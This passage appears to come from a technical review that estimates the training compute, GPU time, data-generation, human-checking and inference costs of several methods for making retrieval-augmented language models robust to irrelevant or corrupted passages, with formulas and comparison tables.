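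$$C \approx 6ND$$

The rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers, which matter little for inputs of a few hundred tokens.

LoRA and QLoRA still run every token forward and backward through the whole model. They skip only computing gradients for the frozen weights, which reduces training compute to about $4ND$. Many training programs then cancel this reduction by repeating the forward pass instead of storing its intermediate results.

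These methods mainly save memory. Full fine-tuning with a standard optimiser needs about 16 bytes per weight, or 208 GB for a model with 13 billion weights, which is more than the 141 GB on an H200 GPU. QLoRA stores each fixed weight in half a byte, so the fixed weights take 6.5 GB, and it needs some more memory for the added weights and intermediate results. This is why Yoran and colleagues could train on a single GPU.

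Training only the last layers can save more operations, because backpropagation can stop at those layers. Training the last three of 32 layers takes about $2 + 4 \times 3/32 \approx 2.4$ operations per weight and token. NeuRIT, the method of Lee and colleagues, saves less because it also trains neurons in the middle layers. Those updates added only 0.3 points of accuracy, so it would be reasonable to leave them out to save computation.

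### A run with 1,000 examples

Suppose a model with 13 billion weights trains on 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each and goes through them five times. The estimate is

$$6 \times (13 \times 10^9) \times (1{,}000 \times 500 \times 5) \approx 2 \times 10^{17}$$

operations, or about 33 minutes on the assumed GPU. With the lower QLoRA count, it is 22 minutes.

Yoran and colleagues report that no RetRobust model took more than 3.5 hours to train on one GPU. That includes models trained on the multi-step datasets, whose examples contain passages for several steps. If the 1,584 StrategyQA examples averaged 1,000 tokens, the estimated training time would rise to 1.7 hours. A slower GPU, or the work of unpacking QLoRA's compressed weights, could explain the rest of the 3.5 hours. Training for the full 3.5 hours would cost only 7 dollars.

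The same calculation for 200,000 examples gives $3.9 \times 10^{19}$ operations, which would take 108 hours and cost about 220 dollars. Scaling up the reported limit instead gives 700 hours and 1,400 dollars. A developer with that much data would probably train on it once rather than five times, at a fifth of the cost.

The next table applies the rule to other training runs from the earlier sections. The operation counts and times are all estimates that assume 500 tokens per example, or 1,000 for RbFT, whose examples contain five passages.

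| Training run | Weights | Examples processed | Operations | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetRobust, Natural Questions, five passes | 13 billion | 5,000 | $2.0 \times 10^{17}$ | 0.5 hours |
| RAAT, one pass over four versions of each question | 7 billion | 18,000 | $3.8 \times 10^{17}$ | 1 hour |
| RbFT, one pass over two tasks | 3 billion | 36,000 | $6.5 \times 10^{17}$ | 1.8 hours |
| Ordinary search results, one pass | 8 billion | 80,000 | $1.9 \times 10^{18}$ | 5 hours |
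| KAFT, largest model | 540 billion | 480,000 | $7.8 \times 10^{20}$ | 2,160 hours |

KAFT, which trains models to follow relevant passages, takes an estimated 4,000 times as much training compute as RetRobust. It uses 96 times as many examples and a model 42 times as large, so comparing only the sizes of the training sets understates the difference.

### Making and checking the examples

For StrategyQA, the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 wrote five solutions per question. Reading or writing a token takes only a forward pass, which is about $2 \times 175 = 350$ billion operations for this model. Training the 13-billion-weight model on a token five times takes $6 \times 13 \times 5 = 390$ billion. Writing the examples therefore takes more computation than training on them if GPT-3 processes more than about 1.1 tokens for every token in the training set.

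The StrategyQA training set has 1,584 examples, or 792,000 tokens at 500 each, so training takes about $3.1 \times 10^{17}$ operations. For the 414 questions that Yoran and colleagues kept, assume a prompt of 1,000 tokens, nearly all of it worked examples, and 200 tokens per solution. The cost then depends on how often GPT-3 reads the prompt:

| GPT-3 reads the prompt | Tokens processed | Operations | Compared with training |
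|---|---|---|---|
| For every solution | 2.48 million | $8.7 \times 10^{17}$ | 2.8 times |
| Once per question | 0.83 million | $2.9 \times 10^{17}$ | 0.9 times |
| Once in total | 0.41 million | $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ | 0.5 times |

If the prompt is never reused, having GPT-3 write the solutions costs almost three times as much as training. Questions that fail the consistency check raise the cost further, because GPT-3 has already written five solutions for each. If half the questions failed, every figure in the table would double.

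Yoran and colleagues also paid for a service to query Google. At an assumed price of one cent per search, searches for 1,000 questions cost 10 dollars, which is more than the GPU time costs. Mixing passage types adds nothing to the search cost, because one search supplies both the top and the lowest-ranked result, and the random passages come from searches for other questions.

Human checking can cost about ten times as much as the GPU. The researchers read 50 solutions for each multi-step dataset, which takes 2.5 hours and costs $75 at three minutes per solution. They read only this sample and used automatic checks to select the training solutions.

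In *ARMOR*, by contrast, annotators inspected every reconstructed chain of reasoning. The training, validation and test sets contain the 16,990 chains they kept. At three minutes each, checking these would take 850 hours and cost about 25,000 dollars.

Language models wrote much of the ARMOR data, including the intermediate questions, the reasoning and five paraphrases of each useful document. To avoid the style of a single model, the researchers prompted several, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and chose at random among the valid outputs. If three models each write 650 tokens per step and a chain averages 2.5 steps, the total is 83 million tokens, which would cost about $830 at an assumed $10 per million. Hidden reasoning could make the price several times higher, but it would probably still be less than the cost of the human work.

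Developers have to regenerate some of this data when they change the base model. The label for whether to search depends on whether that model can answer the question without searching, so they have to run the new model on every training question.

NeuRIT's training summaries are cheaper. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to write summaries of 142 tokens. If the model reads 800 tokens per question and costs $0.40 per million tokens read and $1.60 per million written, 1,000 summaries cost about $0.55. Training on summaries instead of plain answers raised average accuracy by 1.6 points, so they were probably worth the cost.

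NeuRIT's search for neurons adds 16,000 forward and backward passes, because it covers about 400 questions with two passages each and approximates the attribution integral in 20 steps. At 300 tokens per pass, that is $1.5 \times 10^{17}$ operations, not much less than the whole RetRobust run. Handling the 32 layers one at a time raises the total to $4.9 \times 10^{18}$.

### Four versions of each question

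RAAT computes the loss on four versions of a question before it updates the model. Let $K$ be the number of versions and $b$ the number that go through the backward pass. If all versions are equally long, the cost relative to ordinary training on one version is

$$\frac{2K + 4b}{6} = \frac{K + 2b}{3} \quad \text{for full fine-tuning, and} \quad \frac{2K + 2b}{4} = \frac{K + b}{2} \quad \text{for LoRA}$$

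With four versions, this gives:

| Versions in the backward pass | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (only the largest loss) | 2.0 times | 2.5 times |
| 2 (the largest and smallest losses) | 2.7 times | 3.0 times |
| 4 (all losses) | 4.0 times | 4.0 times |

Training on the largest loss alone would need one backward pass. RAAT's penalty also depends on the smallest loss, so RAAT needs two. If it also trains the classification task on all four versions, each version needs a backward pass. These are upper estimates for RAAT because the clean version is shorter, with one passage instead of two.

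Training on a fixed mixture of all four versions also takes four times as much computation as training on one, so RAAT's 2.5-point lead over that mixture required little or no extra computation. RetRobust uses one version of each question, so a comparison with equal computation would train it on 18,000 questions instead of 4,500.

ATM, which trains against an attacking model, needs at least two forward passes per question because its penalty compares the predictions with and without false passages. By the same formula, full fine-tuning takes 1.3 times the usual compute if only the version with false passages goes through the backward pass, and twice the usual compute if both versions do. Training the attacker and generating its passages take additional compute.

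### Reinforcement learning and the cost of validation

In reinforcement learning, the model has to write its own attempts before it can learn from them. *ARMOR* used 857 rounds of 10 questions with two attempts per question, or 17,140 attempts in all. The two competing reinforcement-learning methods used six attempts per question. ARMOR can use fewer because it compares rewards across the whole batch.

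Measuring progress may have used much more compute than the training. After every round, the method runs the model on validation questions to decide which sub-task to train next. If each check covers all 1,727 validation questions once, 857 rounds require about 1.48 million attempts, 86 times as many as the training.

With LoRA, a training attempt takes about 6 operations per weight per token (2 to write it and 4 to learn from it), while a validation attempt takes only the 2 for writing. The full checks would then need about 29 times as much computation as the training. For the model with 4 billion weights, at an assumed 1,000 tokens per attempt, the total is $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ operations, or 34 GPU hours. The real time would be longer, because writing one token at a time leaves much of the GPU idle.

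Testing on a random sample of 50 questions per round would make validation take slightly less computation than training. But a smaller sample would also make the validation score fluctuate more, and the scheduler treats any change in that score as progress. A developer would have to test whether the scheduler still chose well.

The sub-task that rewards good answers also needs a model to grade them. If this sub-task took up a third of the rounds and each check covered the full validation set, GPT-5 would grade about 500,000 attempts. At an assumed $0.001 per attempt, grading would cost $500, several times the price of the GPU time.

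### What more examples might buy

A developer choosing between 1,000 and 200,000 training examples would want to know how accuracy changes with training-set size. The RetRobust experiments do not show this, because they used only one size per dataset. Combining results from different studies does not show it either, because their models, passages and metrics also differ.

Measuring the lower part of the curve with three runs each on 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 examples would take about 20 hours and cost 40 dollars. One run at each size would take at most 6.6 hours in total by the reported limit, because the four together take less than twice as long as training on 1,000 examples alone. The repetitions are necessary because results vary between runs. For the RetRobust mixture, Yoran and colleagues report standard deviations of up to 0.6 points on Natural Questions and 1.8 on StrategyQA, which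 would make small gains from extra data hard to detect.

Whether a larger training set is worth its cost depends on how many questions the model will answer. Suppose training on 200,000 examples costs 1,400 dollars, compared with 7 dollars for a smaller set, and raises accuracy by two percentage points (an invented figure). The model would give 20,000 more correct answers over a million questions, at about 7 cents each, but only 200 more over 10,000 questions, at about 7 dollars each. Neither figure includes the cost of making the additional examples.

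### The time RobustRAG adds to an answer

RobustRAG needs no training, but it adds work to every question. Xiang and colleagues measured the average time per question with Mistral-7B on one A100, with ten passages in separate groups. The numbers in brackets compare each time with ordinary RAG:

| Task | Worked examples in the prompt | Ordinary RAG | Keyword | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 1 | 0.44 s | 1.22 s (2.77) | 0.51 s (1.16) |
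| RealtimeQA, short answers | 4 | 0.46 s | 1.68 s (3.65) | 1.32 s (2.87) |
| Biographies | 1 | 7.69 s | 14.90 s (1.94) | 9.62 s (1.25) |

On multiple-choice questions without worked examples, RobustRAG with majority voting took 0.62 seconds and ordinary RAG took 0.38, a ratio of 1.63. Across all the tests, RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG, although it queries the model ten times.

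The ratio stays well below ten because each of RobustRAG's ten queries contains one passage instead of all ten. Let $P$ be the length of a passage and $E$ the length of everything else in the prompt. RobustRAG processes $10(E + P)$ tokens and ordinary RAG processes $E + 10P$. If a passage has 200 tokens and the rest of the prompt has 100, the ratio is 3,000 to 2,100, or 1.4. If worked examples increase the rest to 900 tokens, the ratio is 11,000 to 2,900, or 3.8. This explains why three more worked examples hardly slowed ordinary RAG but more than doubled the time for decoding aggregation.

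Xiang and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the model so that it doesn't need worked examples. They also suggest changing the program to process the part of the prompt shared by all ten queries only once. RobustRAG would then process about as many tokens as ordinary RAG.

Keyword aggregation is slower than decoding aggregation because it generates the final answer after the ten separate answers. For a biography, this means generating long text in two successive rounds, which is consistent with it taking almost twice as long.

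The measured times may understate the effect on a busy service. A GPU with spare capacity can process the ten queries together, but under heavy load they take capacity from other users. With keyword aggregation, a developer who pays a commercial provider by the token would also have to pay for eleven answers per question.

### Why certification costs more than answering

Keyword aggregation generates one final answer per question, but certification requires generating an answer for every keyword list an attacker could cause. The latency measurements do not include the time this takes.

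The computing time depends on how many keywords the attacker can control. The earlier *General Hospital* example had two such keywords and four lists. If the final answer takes 0.4 seconds for each list, an assumption based on the times for ordinary RAG, the four lists take less than two seconds. Fifteen keywords produce 32,768 lists, which would take 3.6 hours for a single question. A hundred such questions would take 15 days on one GPU, although processing several lists at once would shorten this.

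Five uncorrupted passages could produce fifteen keywords if each suggests a different two-word name. The extraction program counts both single words and phrases, so a wrong name such as "Billy Miller" can contribute three keywords: "Billy", "Miller" and the full name. Certification takes less computation and is more likely to succeed when models answer briefly and consistently.

The judge adds to the cost for long answers, so Xiang and colleagues graded only a sample of the possible biographies in some tests.

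Certifying against rewritten passages increases the number of cases to check, because the attacker can choose which passages to replace. With ten passages in separate groups, there are 10 cases for one rewritten passage and 45 for two. If groups contain several passages, the position of the attacker's text also matters, so one rewritten passage gives up to 100 cases before the developer removes duplicates.

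Majority votes are an exception, because checking the lead among the honest votes takes no more work than answering the question.

Developers certify in advance, so users do not have to wait for certification. Randomised smoothing, a way of certifying classifiers, runs the model on many randomly altered copies of each input. According to Xiang and colleagues, this takes more than 100 times as much computation as ordinary classification. RobustRAG has a much smaller overhead per answer, but developers must repeat certification whenever they change the model or the prompt.

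### When training becomes cheaper than a second answer

The entailment filter requires no training but generates a second answer, without retrieval, for every question. If that answer involves $t$ tokens, including the prompt, it costs $2Nt$ operations. Training on $D$ tokens costs $6ND$, so training becomes cheaper after

$$Q = \frac{6ND}{2Nt} = \frac{3D}{t}$$

questions. The size of the model cancels out. For the 1,000-example run, $D$ is 2.5 million. If the second answer involves 500 tokens, most of them worked examples, training pays for itself after 15,000 questions, or 10,000 with the lower LoRA count. With 200,000 examples, it takes 3 million questions. The entailment model itself adds only about 2% to the cost of the second answer.

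Measured times give a similar result. The reported limit for training is 3.5 hours, or 12,600 seconds, and ordinary RAG took Mistral-7B up to 0.46 seconds per short answer. If a second answer takes the same time, avoiding it makes up for the training time after about 27,000 questions.

Human work changes the result much more than the choice of formula. The 75 dollars for checking one multi-step dataset would pay for 37.5 GPU hours. Including it raises the break-even point to about 320,000 questions:

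| Questions per day | Days until training pays, GPU time only | Days with human checking |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 274 | 3,209 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 32 |

A busy public service would recover the cost of training within weeks, but a small internal one would probably replace its model before recovering that cost. The filter also discards useful passages, so price is not the only consideration.

Other additions to the answering stage can require more computation without improving accuracy. RankCoT has a model write a reasoned summary of the passages before the main model answers. In tests by Lee and colleagues, it raised average accuracy from 60.1% to 60.6% for Llama-3-8B without extra training, but lowered it from 66.3% to 64.0% for the version trained with NeuRIT. That version had learned to extract evidence from the original passages, which the summaries replaced.

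### What has to be paid for again

Each new base model requires new training, and the benefit varies by model. When Lee and colleagues applied NeuRIT to five models, average accuracy rose by 6.2 points for Llama-3-8B and 5.7 for Llama-2-13B, but only 2.8 for Qwen3-8B, 2.6 for Qwen-2.5-14B and 1.5 for Mistral-7B. A developer who switched from Llama-3 to Mistral would need roughly the same training for about a quarter of the gain.

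A new retriever may not require new training. NeuRIT's default retriever was SPLADE-v3, which the researchers also used to find the neurons. When they switched to Contriever for answering without retraining the model, its average over five datasets fell from 70.1% to 67.3%. The untrained model's average fell from 63.5% to 60.3%, so NeuRIT's lead over it grew slightly, from 6.6 points to 7.0. PA-RAG's lead over the untrained model shrank from 4.2 points to 3.2.
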